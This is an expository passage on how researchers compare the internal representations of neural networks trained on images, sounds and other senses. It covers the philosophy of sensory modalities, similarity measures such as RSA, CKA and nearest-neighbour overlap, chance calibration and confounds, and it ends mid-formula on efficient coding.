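# Comparing representations learned from different senses in neural networks

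## Sensory modalities, learned representations and the first comparison

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. Engineers train some on photographs and others on sound recordings, touch-sensor readings or measurements of odorous molecules. Each network develops its own internal code for its input, and researchers can record and compare these codes. The results matter to engineers who want to know how much the kind of input shapes what a network learns, and to philosophers of perception, who have long asked why seeing feels different from hearing or smelling.

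### From signals to representations

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation value, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. Under a typical rule described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them, so an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 contribute 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and, in most networks, applies a fixed function to the sum to get its own activation.

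Units are arranged in layers. Input units receive the data, output units give the result, and hidden units lie between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares input units to sensory neurons, output units to motor neurons, and hidden units to all other neurons. When an input arrives, each unit in a layer takes on a value. The ordered list of these values, called the activation vector, is the layer's representation of the input. If a layer has three units, the vector is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. If it has a thousand, the vector is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which nobody can draw but where distances work the same way.

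These vectors result from training, which usually starts from random weights. The network produces an output, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these steps, the hidden layers respond to inputs in an orderly way that no engineer specified, which is why researchers call the representations learned. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into a representation.

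Neural networks take numbers as input, so images and sounds must first be converted into numbers. A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. A colour image 224 pixels square is therefore 150,528 numbers. For sound, a microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second, and the resulting sequence of values is called the waveform. A common rate for speech is 16,000 values per second. Engineers often convert the waveform into a spectrogram by cutting it into short overlapping slices and computing how much energy each slice has at each frequency. The result is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other.

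A network designed for pictures can process a spectrogram because both are grids, but position matters differently in each. A dog moved to the top of a photograph is still the same dog, while a sound moved up a spectrogram has a higher pitch. The numbers inside the network have no label showing whether they came from light or air pressure. Any trace of the sense must lie in the patterns among those numbers or in design choices that engineers made for one kind of signal.

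### What makes something a sense

Philosophers disagree about what separates one sense, or sensory modality, from another. Most start from four criteria that H. P. Grice proposed in a 1962 essay, reprinted in *Vision and Mind* (Noe and Thompson, 2002). Senses might differ in the features they make us aware of, such as colour for sight and pitch for hearing, or in the special character of the experiences, which we know by introspection. They might also differ in the external stimulus (light, sound waves, contact) or in the internal mechanism (the sense organ and its connections to the brain). Grice thought it likely that no single criterion was essential.

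*Taxonomising the Senses* (Macpherson, 2011) explains that all four criteria agree in ordinary human sight and hearing. In other animals, the criteria can conflict. A bat that hunts by echo takes in pressure waves through its ears, which suggests hearing, but it detects the size, shape and position of objects at a distance, which suggests sight.

The stimulus criterion is the easiest to apply to networks, though only indirectly, since a camera responds to light and a microphone to pressure waves, and the network receives the numbers they record. In this sense, a network's modality is the kind of signal it trained on, which is what engineers mean by a vision model or an audio model. A known weakness of the criterion is that two senses can respond to the same class of energy. The philosopher Brian Keeley proposed dropping perceived features and experience from the definition and counting senses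 by the class of physical energy involved, together with an organ that evolved to respond to it and behaviour that depends on it. Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, responds with the example of the pit viper, whose eyes and facial pits both detect electromagnetic radiation, in bands that do not overlap, and are counted as two senses by scientists who study the animal. The same difficulty arises with a network trained on thermal images and one trained on ordinary photographs.

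The criterion that distinguishes senses by the features perceived through them, or their content, can also apply to networks if one accepts that a system may represent things without experiencing them. Macpherson describes a version in which the relevant content belongs to unconscious information-processing states, and nothing in that version obviously excludes a network. But different senses can share content. Grice imagined a man with a half-crown on one palm and a penny on the other, who reports that the half-crown looks larger though the coins feel the same size. Both sight and touch detect size, so a list of the features he detects does not show which judgment came from which sense. An image network and a touch network may likewise both detect shape, which is one reason to expect their representations to be somewhat similar.

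The mechanism criterion applies only weakly to neural networks, because a network has an architecture but no eye or ear, and engineers often use one architecture for several kinds of signal. Sorting networks by the character of their experience requires assuming that they have experiences. Even for animals, philosophers have not settled what distinguishes one sense from another, and O'Callaghan (2021) still found no satisfactory account.

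Text fits nearly all these criteria poorly, yet researchers compare images with text more often than with anything else. Language models are large and plentiful, and the internet has enormous numbers of captioned pictures. But text has no form of energy or sense organ of its own. A person can read the same sentence by eye, read it by fingertip in Braille, or hear it read aloud. A language model trains on symbols that people wrote after perceiving, sorting and naming things. If its representations resemble those of an image network, some of the resemblance may come from that human sorting, so it is at best indirect evidence about how sight compares with hearing or touch.

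### Experience and its explanatory gaps

Phenomenal character is what an experience is like for the one who has it. In *Representationalism and sensory modalities*, Bourget (2017) defines it as whatever distinguishes one such experience from another. The look of red differs in phenomenal character from the look of green, and both differ from the sound of a trumpet.

Philosophers disagree about whether phenomenal character goes beyond content. Ned Block argues that seeing something fall from above and hearing it fall from above can represent exactly the same thing but feel different. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye reply that the visual experience also represents colours and the auditory one also represents sounds. On their view, the two experiences would feel the same without these additions. Block reports that when he imagines the experiences without them, the difference remains. Bourget, who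 finds Dretske and Tye's reply plausible, cannot imagine the experiences that way at all. If Block is right, an image encoder and a sound encoder could represent exactly the same things about a falling object, and there would still be a difference between seeing and hearing it that their match does not capture.

Hurley and Noë (2003), in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, distinguish two kinds of gap in explaining experience. The absolute gap concerns why any neural process comes with experience at all. The comparative gaps concern why the experience is of one kind rather than another. Some are between senses, such as why certain neural activity gives rise to visual rather than auditory experience. Others are within a sense, such as why it gives rise to an experience of red rather than green. Hurley and Noë set the absolute gap aside and try to close the comparative ones by looking beyond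 neural activity to the dynamic relations between brain, body and world.

Comparing representations cannot address the absolute gap, because the similarity score between two networks would be the same whether both have experiences or neither does. The comparative gaps are a more reasonable target, since a difference between representations might explain a difference between experiences. But identifying the source of the input is not enough to explain that difference. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Johannes Müller held that neural activity is visual because it is triggered by stimulation of the retina rather than the cochlea. Hurley and Noë object that this does not explain why a difference in source should produce the difference between seeing and hearing. Similarly, the label "vision model" identifies a network's training data but does not explain how training on that data changed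 the network.

### The colour networks of 1998

An early numerical method for comparing neural networks came out of a dispute about meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that two concepts are similar in meaning to the extent that their activation vectors lie close together in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named this view state-space semantics and criticized it in their 1992 book *Holism*. They argued that closeness makes sense within one space, but that each person has a separate space. Before we can say that two people's concepts occupy similar positions, we must establish that their spaces have the same dimensions and that those dimensions have the same meaning. The theory therefore relies on the sameness of meaning it was supposed to explain.

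Two neural networks are hard to compare because they may have different numbers of hidden units and entirely different weights, so that unit 2 in one has no counterpart in the other. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) accepted that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same space, but argued that these relations can be compared across spaces. Researchers already drew tree diagrams showing which inputs a network grouped together, but they could compare two trees only by eye, so Laakso and Cottrell wanted a numerical comparison.

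Their method ignores the dimensions and compares distances. Networks X and Y both receive the same *m* stimuli. For each pair of stimuli *i* and *j*, the method computes the straight-line distance between their activation vectors in network X, ‖x*ᵢ* − x*ⱼ*‖. This gives a list of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The method then computes the same list for network Y and correlates the two. Shifting, rotating or mirroring either space leaves its distances unchanged, and correlation also ignores overall scale. The networks can have different numbers of units because both lists have one entry per pair of stimuli. Ten years later, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) developed a formal method for neuroscience on the same principle in *Representational Similarity Analysis*.

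For stimuli Laakso and Cottrell took 627 colour samples, each with a spectrophotometer's readings of its light across the visible spectrum, from 400 to 700 nanometres. That makes 196,251 pairs. The networks had to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. What varied was the form in which a sample reached the input layer, and the authors likened the four encodings to the sensory systems of different species:

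- The "real" encoding gave 12 of the readings as decimals between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each of the 12 readings as an eight-digit binary number, for 96 inputs of 0 or 1.
- The Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units as a smooth bump centred on its value.
- The sequential encoding dropped the readings and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

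The last of these is less arbitrary than it appears, because the list was ordered by colour, with 115 reds, then 120 yellows, and so on. A sample's number therefore carried distorted information about its category. Sample 245 was as close to sample 345 as to sample 244, because each differs from it by one in a single digit.

Each network had one hidden layer of three units. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, from different random starting weights, using 523 samples for training and holding out 104 to decide when to stop. Then they presented all the samples and recorded the hidden layer's activations. Networks that shared an encoding correlated above 0.87 in every case. Correlations between networks with different encodings were also high, but they need to be compared with the correlations among the raw inputs.

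| Encodings compared | Correlation of distances among inputs | Correlation of distances in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Real and Gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| Binary and real | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Binary and Gaussian | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Sequential and each of the others | close to 0 | somewhat lower than 0.8 |

Three of the four encodings were thus alike before training. Laakso and Cottrell had not expected this, since greens and other colours were intermixed in the tree diagrams of the inputs. The real and Gaussian encodings had almost no room to converge, so their high score after training is no evidence that they did. The binary networks moved somewhat closer to the other two. Only the sequential encoding began with an unrelated geometry, which makes it the most informative case, and it showed the weakest agreement.

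A second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one unit to ten, using all 61 readings for the real encoding and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, size made little difference, and networks with the same encoding but different sizes correlated at 0.934 on average, for both encodings. The hidden layers did not simply copy the input, as their average correlation with it was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential. But the correlation between real and sequential networks dropped to about 0.3. The authors thought shorter training was the most likely cause. They may be right, but they did not test this by training the networks for longer, and the drop occurred in the only comparison where the inputs differed substantially.

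The shared task is another reason for caution. Every network learned the same five labels, and a network that separates five categories must push their members apart in its hidden layer. If the categories are similar in size, about four in five pairs join samples of different colours, so this common separation can account for much of a high correlation. Laakso and Cottrell explicitly asked whether different "species" would agree internally once they all divided up the world in the same way, and showed that they can. Their result does not establish whether networks would agree without a common set of labels, or across senses. Three encodings described the light from the samples, the fourth indexed the same samples in order of colour, and no network received sound, touch or smell as input.

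Churchland welcomed the method as "a decisive answer" to his critics. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties that a thinker ascribes to things. A method that matches brain states across different numbers of neurons does not thereby match meanings. Suppose my concept of a rock has a place on only three dimensions, hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours has the same place on all three, but your space has a fourth dimension for how animate a thing is, and you take rocks to be livelier than turtles. Our concepts differ even though the shared part of our spaces matches perfectly.

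The example counts against inferring shared meaning from a shared region of space. It is a weaker objection to the experiment, where all the networks sorted the same samples under the same five names. But the common meaning then depends in large part on those names, which the experimenters supplied, and not on the distances alone.

The same gap exists between representation and experience. Fodor and Lepore knew the work as an unpublished manuscript titled "Qualia and cluster analysis", qualia being the felt qualities of experience. The published version is more guarded. Laakso and Cottrell allow that we may be unable to compare experiences and propose comparing neural representations instead. Drawing conclusions about experiences from that comparison requires a further premise connecting the two, which a correlation between representations does not provide, however high it is.

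Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a network trained on sound arranges things differently in its representations from a network trained on images, once both have learned well. Experiments can settle this with encoders for several senses, inputs that correspond across those senses, and a measure with known biases. The second is whether such a difference, or its absence, would bear on what hearing and seeing are like. That depends on whether an experience gets its phenomenal character from its similarities to other experiences, from how the perceiver acts on the world, or from something that no list of activations records.

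## How the representations of two networks are compared

Most measures of similarity between networks need a list of items that both networks have processed. Laakso and Cottrell, whose distance correlations anticipated representational similarity analysis (RSA), used 627 colour samples. Networks for different senses have no such list, because a vision network cannot take a sound as input. An engineer can give it a spectrogram of the sound, but the network then responds to a picture of streaks, and its response is little evidence of how a hearing network would represent a barking dog.

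### Pairing a sight with a sound

Researchers usually pair the inputs to the two networks. For vision and audio, a pair can be a frame and the soundtrack from the same video clip, such as one of a barking dog. A thousand clips then give two lists of a thousand items in the same order. For vision and language, the pair is a picture and its caption. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia.

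Pairing assumes that both halves of a pair are about the same thing, but often this is only partly true. A video frame may show a parked car while the soundtrack contains only birdsong. A low score can then come from bad pairs rather than from any difference between the networks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models match vision models more closely as they become more capable, but only if the captions paired with the images are clean and informative enough.

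Some comparisons don't need paired inputs, because researchers compute a property within each network and compare the results. The vision network can be given photographs and the audio network unrelated recordings. One such property is dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary. A common estimate, the participation ratio, takes the variance λ along each independent direction and computes (Σλ)²/Σλ². Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. Another property is spatial order. If a network's units have positions on a grid, researchers can check whether nearby units respond to similar inputs. These comparisons are coarse. Two networks can both have a dimensionality of 40 even if one represents dogs as more similar to cats than to cars and the other does the reverse.

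Gromov–Wasserstein alignment searches for a pairing between sounds and pictures using the distances between representations within each network. Unlike the measures for paired items, it uses no information about which sound belongs to which picture.

### Four measures for paired items

Suppose there are *n* paired items. Let X be a table of the image network's activations, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the sound network. Researchers usually centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean before comparing them.

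Any measure must ignore some differences between X and Y, such as the arbitrary order in which a network's units are numbered. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six groups of changes that a measure may ignore: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the space, rescaling it evenly, shifting it, applying any reversible linear map, and combining such a map with a shift. A measure that ignores every reversible linear map will treat almost any two networks as identical once they have more units than there are items, because a linear map can then turn nearly any arrangement of the items into any other.

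RSA correlates the two networks' lists of distances between items, D and D′, as Laakso and Cottrell did. Gröger and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(D), rank(D′))

This version is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scale, and by any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order from smallest to largest. Two networks can therefore match even if one places dogs ten times as far from cars as from cats and the other only twice as far.

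Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products. The inner product of two items is the sum, over all units, of one item's activation times the other's, and it is large when their vectors are long and point the same way. Let K be the *n* × *n* table of inner products in the image network and L the table for the sound network. Linear CKA is then

CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² · Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²)

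with each sum running over all *i* and *j*. The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. CKA ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale, and centring removes shifts. It does not ignore relative size. A direction with ten times the spread of another contributes a hundred times as much to the inner products, so the difference between animals and vehicles can drown out all the differences among dogs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA as a measure for networks. It passed a test that several older measures failed, which was to find the corresponding layers in two copies of a network trained from different random weights.

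Procrustes distance turns one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as possible. Write ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and let Q be any rotation or reflection:

*d* = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Gröger and colleagues convert the distance into a score, 1 − *d*/‖Y‖. Rotation and reflection don't affect the measure, and neither do shifts if the data are centred, but differences in scale do unless the researcher removes them first. X and Y must have the same number of columns, so the researcher must either add columns of zeros to the narrower table or remove the least informative directions from the wider one.

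Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap became the main yardstick for comparing vision with language through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). For each item *i*, let A(*i*) be its *k* nearest neighbours in the image network and B(*i*) its *k* nearest in the sound network. The score is the average share in common:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |A(*i*) ∩ B(*i*)| / *k*

The score depends only on which items appear in the two lists, so it would stay the same if all the animals moved ten times farther from the vehicles. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, agreement on the lists is a weaker requirement than agreement on distances. Perfect overlap at every *k* is a stronger requirement. If no distances are tied, it is equivalent to the two networks always agreeing on which of two items is closer to a third.

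The effect of *k* depends on the size of the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the overlap rises to 1 for any two networks as *k* approaches the size of the set. Most studies fix *k* at 10, which is roughly the closest one per cent of 1,024 items but only the closest thousandth of one per cent of a million. In the larger set, the items competing to be among the 10 nearest may be near-duplicates, so the score can fall because the test is harder.

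### A worked example

An image network and a sound network might each place four items on a line. The image network puts dog, cat, car and train at 0, 1, 5 and 7. The sound network puts them at 0, 2, 7 and 6. The six distances between pairs of items in each network are as follows.

| Pair | Image network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 7 |
| Dog and train | 7 | 6 |
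| Cat and car | 4 | 5 |
| Cat and train | 6 | 4 |
| Car and train | 2 | 1 |

In both networks, the dog and the cat are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the train, so the overlap at *k* = 1 is a perfect 1. The distances agree less closely. Their Pearson correlation is about 0.78 and their Spearman correlation about 0.66, mainly because the train is farthest from the animals in one network and the car is farthest in the other. Linear CKA is 0.85 and the Procrustes score is 0.61.

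All of these numbers are correct. The two networks group the items identically, but the positions of the groups relative to each other match only partly. Even the neighbour measure's result depends on *k*. At *k* = 2 the overlap falls to 0.75, because the dog's second neighbour is the car in one network and the train in the other. At *k* = 3 it returns to 1, but only because there are just three other items, so all of them count as neighbours. A reported "similarity" between sight and sound therefore means very little unless the paper names the measure.

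The same four items show what can happen without labels. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment looks for a table Γ, whose entry Γ*ᵢₖ* is the share of item *i* in one network assigned to item *k* in the other, and chooses it to minimise

Σ (D*ᵢⱼ* − D′*ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ*Γ*ⱼₗ*

An assignment scores well if it matches items that are close together in one space to items that are close together in the other. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this method with RSA, which takes the correspondence between items as given. Twenty items can be paired in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so recovering the true pairing is much stronger evidence of a match than a high correlation.

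Gromov–Wasserstein alignment pairs the four items here wrongly because the two arrangements are mirror images. Subtracting each image position from 7 gives 7, 6, 2 and 0, which are the positions of car, train, cat and dog in the sound network. The method therefore matches the picture of the dog to the sound of the car, and the picture of the cat to the sound of the train. With this matching, the squared differences between distances add up to zero over the six pairs of items, while with the true pairing they add up to 12. *From Plato to Aristotle* makes the general point that alignment without pairs also depends on whether each space alone contains enough information to identify the correspondence. Large, irregular sets of items are less likely to have such a mirror image, but they make the search difficult. It can settle on an assignment that no small change improves, even though a better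 one exists. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), which compares people with language models, deals with this by restarting the search from many random assignments.

### Linear mapping and stitching

A different approach is to ask how much use one network's representations would be to the other. In linear mapping, a researcher looks for a table of weights B that predicts the image network's activations from the sound network's, and scores the fit as

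R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) includes this least-squares fit among its indices of similarity. The score ignores any reversible linear change to the sound network, so it can be high even when the two geometries are quite different. It also depends on which network is used to predict the other. If the sound network has kept only the difference between animals and vehicles, the image network may predict its activations very well while the reverse prediction fails. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams warns against confusing prediction with geometric similarity. A good prediction means that one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas a high geometric score means that both organise it in the same way. When there are more units than items, the weights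 can fit almost anything, so the researcher has to test them on pairs left out of the fitting.

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network, such as a sound network, to the late layers of another, such as an image network. Both sets of layers are frozen, and only a small connecting layer, usually a linear one, is trained. If the hybrid identifies dogs from their barks about as reliably as the image network does from photographs, the image network's late layers can use the sound network's representations. Unlike linear mapping, which penalises every mismatch according to its size, stitching penalises only mismatches that affect performance on the task.

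Stitching is more relevant to function and less informative about geometry, because the connecting layer can stretch and compress the space. The layer may also learn part of the task itself. A sensible control is to stitch in a network with random weights and measure how much of the performance remains.

### Scores that arise by chance

Two tables of random numbers can have a CKA of 0.5, which could be mistaken for substantial agreement. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the networks' width *d*, the number of units in the layer. When two unrelated networks are compared on *n* items, chance CKA grows with *d*/*n*. For independent Gaussian noise, the CKA formula gives a chance score of about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.5 for 1,024 items and 1,024 units, and 0.8 for the same number of items and 4,096 units.

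The cause is the diagonals of K and L, which hold each item's inner product with itself and are large in every network. As random vectors gain dimensions, the inner products between different items shrink in comparison, until both tables have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. The tables then match, though the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that even when two networks share a genuine but partial signal, CKA on a fixed number of items still approaches 1 as width increases.

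Chance neighbour overlap is much smaller. If the networks are unrelated, each of an item's *k* neighbours in one network has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among its *k* neighbours in the other, so the expected score is also *k*/(*n* − 1). For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, that is just under 0.01 at any width. Procrustes scores also have the width problem, whereas RSA's chance level stays near zero in the simulations. The RSA result is a little surprising, because Williams points out that RSA and CKA become formally equivalent once RSA centres the data. However, ordinary RSA leaves out the diagonal and correlates only distances between different items.

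Depth is the other confounder, and it affects every measure. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision network should correspond to which layer of a sound network, so researchers often compare all of them and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs of layers. Even if all 768 scores were due to chance, the highest would be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models with 2 to 128 layers, filled with random numbers, and the best CKA rose with the number of layers. Large models tend to be both wide and deep, so both confounders raise their scores. When a graph shows similarity rising with model size, these two effects may account for the whole rise.

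Their correction estimates the chance level by shuffling the pairs:

1. Compute the score *s* for the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the order of the sound items, so that the frame of the barking dog may now go with the soundtrack of a train, and compute the score again. Widths, distances and the number of items all stay as they were. Only the correspondence is gone.
3. Repeat this *m* times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
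4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the true one and read off a threshold τ. With 200 shuffles and a significance level of 5 per cent, τ is the 191st of the 201 values, so the true score has to be among the top ten to exceed it.
5. Compute the *p*-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffles that scored at least *s*, divided by *m* + 1.
6. Rescale what is left above the threshold: calibrated score = max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

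A perfect match keeps its score of 1 under this rule, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

The right comparison for the highest score across many pairs of layers is the distribution of highest scores under chance. To estimate it, the researcher shuffles the items, applies the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recomputes the score for every pair of layers and keeps the highest, then repeats this with new shuffles. Correcting each pair separately first and then picking the highest score does not work, and in the simulations the result still rose with depth.

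There are only 24 ways to pair the four items from the worked example, few enough to check them all. Eight of the 24 give a perfect overlap at *k* = 1, so a pairing chosen at random has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. Five give a Pearson correlation at least as high as the true pairing's 0.78. Four items are therefore too few to support any conclusion about the two networks.

Shuffling assumes that the pairs are interchangeable. If fifty clips come from the same film, they resemble each other in both picture and sound, so the researcher has to shuffle within or between films instead of across the whole set. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) resamples its items 1,000 times to estimate how much the overlap varies from sample to sample. This is good practice, but error bars can't replace calibration, because a score can be inflated by a similar amount in every sample.

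Calibration sets a floor for similarity scores. It removes much of the growth of CKA with model size, which matters for the claim that networks converge. But it doesn't show what counts as a high score. For that, researchers can use a same-modality ceiling, which is the score that two good vision networks or two good audio networks reach with each other. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* adds such baselines for vision and language. Without a ceiling, a calibrated overlap of 0.2 could be a weak resemblance or nearly all the resemblance that two separately trained networks ever show.

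### Similar geometry, different features

A high RSA score can mislead even when it is well above chance. RSA compares only the distances between each network's representations, so it doesn't show which features of the input produced those distances. For example, one system might sort objects by how shiny they are and another by their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, and dogs are neither. The two systems will therefore have similar distances on a set of such objects, even though one represents shininess and the other represents shape.

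Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that two networks can have a high RSA score even when they rely on different features. They trained one network to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained another on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a location that gave away the category. They placed these pixels closer together for categories that the ordinary network represented more similarly. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying marked images perfectly and unmarked ones at near chance, while the ordinary network ignored it. Yet on marked images, the RSA score between the two was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel locations were unrelated to the ordinary network's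 similarities, and it was low on images without the pixel.

The team then did the same with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. They arranged small patches to follow the distances in the neural activity. A network that used only the patches matched the macaque data as well as one trained on natural images.

The last experiment partly answers the fair objection that these confounds were tailored to the brain data. The researchers placed the pixels without looking at that data. They followed the category hierarchy instead, with animate things near each other and away from inanimate ones, and faces near other faces. The resulting network matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did, while random placement scored significantly lower. Real features such as colour and texture may well follow the same hierarchy.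 Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such a confound is plausible, not that one affected any published result. The philosopher Bojana Grujičić reaches a related conclusion in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, arguing that RSA does not settle whether a network shows how the brain actually recognises objects.

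Comparisons across senses seem especially vulnerable to this problem. An audio network might separate indoor from outdoor clips by their echo, while a vision network might separate them by whether sky is visible. The distances would agree, and the shuffling test would show that the agreement is not due to chance. But the agreement would reflect where people film things, and the networks might have nothing in common in how they represent dogs.

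One can reply that the distances between items are the representation, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that their results matter even on this view, because the geometry changes with the test images. Two systems can match on one set of images and differ on another, so anyone who claims that two networks share a geometry needs to specify the items.

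### Geometry and computation

Dujmović and colleagues showed that different computations can have similar geometries. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study the reverse case in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They ask how far the geometry of a network with one hidden layer can change while its output stays exactly the same for every input. Three basic changes alter the geometry without affecting the output. Adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero changes the distances in the layer. Copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies makes that unit's feature count more. In networks whose units pass on positive sums and block negative ones, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten increases its activity.

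These changes can make the similarity tables of two networks with identical behaviour almost uncorrelated, while networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated tables. This mismatch between similarity and function can be greater in networks with more spare units.

The neurons' preferred stimuli can affect a comparison of representations even when no neuron is redundant. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, a stimulus from the north activates one neuron and a stimulus from the east activates another, so the inner product between the two responses is 0. If all the preferences are rotated by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons, one of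 which responds to both north and east, and the inner product is 0.5. The geometry differs, but a simple readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

Trained networks may not often differ this much, because the worst case assumes an arbitrary choice among equivalent solutions, and training does not choose arbitrarily. Theiss and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a network with the smallest weights that will do the job has a unique geometry, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) reports a similar result for simpler, linear networks. In general, these networks can compute the same function with different representations, but those that must tolerate random disturbances to their weights have little freedom and need representations specific to the task. Ordinary training often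 favours small weights and involves noise, so it probably restores some of the link between function and representation. Nobody has established how much it restores in large encoders for sight or sound.

Training also introduces a bias. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can detect and a hard one that requires a complicated combination. The network reported both correctly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. RSA therefore rated this network as very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained only on the hard feature were not rated as very similar to each other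 either. When the networks being compared were trained on different senses, a high score could mean that both learned the same few easy distinctions. They could also score low despite having learned the same difficult distinction, if they represent it in different ways.

The extreme case is homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates on encrypted data without decrypting them, and the encrypted values at each step show no readable trace of what they stand for. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show that orderly computation does not require orderly representations. They do not conclude that comparison is pointless, since the easy features are real and influence behaviour. If networks often resemble each other even though they could in principle differ so much, there may also be shared constraints on what they can learn efficiently.

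Some of the disagreement depends on how similarity is defined. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity by what can be reconstructed about the input from the representations. Under that definition, similar representations guarantee similar performance on every task that depends on the input, though the reverse does not hold. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap do not give this guarantee because they compare how representations are arranged, without reconstructing anything from them. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) treats it as an open question which existing measures reliably reflect differences in behaviour.

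Williams counts well over 30 methods in use and advises researchers to report several. Doing so helps catch what a single measure misses, but a confound in the items can still raise all the scores at once. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later workshop paper on the telltale-pixel experiments, recommends changing the images so that features that normally occur together no longer do. With paired clips, a researcher could record barking dogs both indoors and outdoors, and trains both in stations and in open country. The researcher could then check whether the two networks still agree when echo and sky no longer distinguish the dogs from the trains.

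## The case that each sense leaves its own kind of representation

Photographs and sound recordings have different regularities. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same object and so have similar values, while a voice has energy at several widely spaced frequencies at once. Training adjusts a network to the regularities in its data, so networks trained on different senses should learn different representations. The oldest evidence for this comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to explain why cells in the visual and auditory systems respond as they do.

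### Efficient codes for images and sounds

According to the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory systems evolved to transmit signals with little redundancy. Photographs are highly redundant because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Sounds have other redundancies, so an efficient code for sounds should differ from one for images.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied the idea to simple cells in the primary visual cortex. A cell's receptive field is the part or pattern of the input that drives it. For a simple cell, this is an edge or stripe at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field asked whether a program would arrive at the same receptive fields if it only had to describe natural images economically. The program approximates a small image patch *I* by adding up learned patterns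 φ*ᵢ*, each multiplied by a coefficient *aᵢ*, and adjusts patterns and coefficients to minimise

*E* = Σ [*I* − Σ *aᵢ*φ*ᵢ*]² + λ Σ *S*(*aᵢ*/σ)

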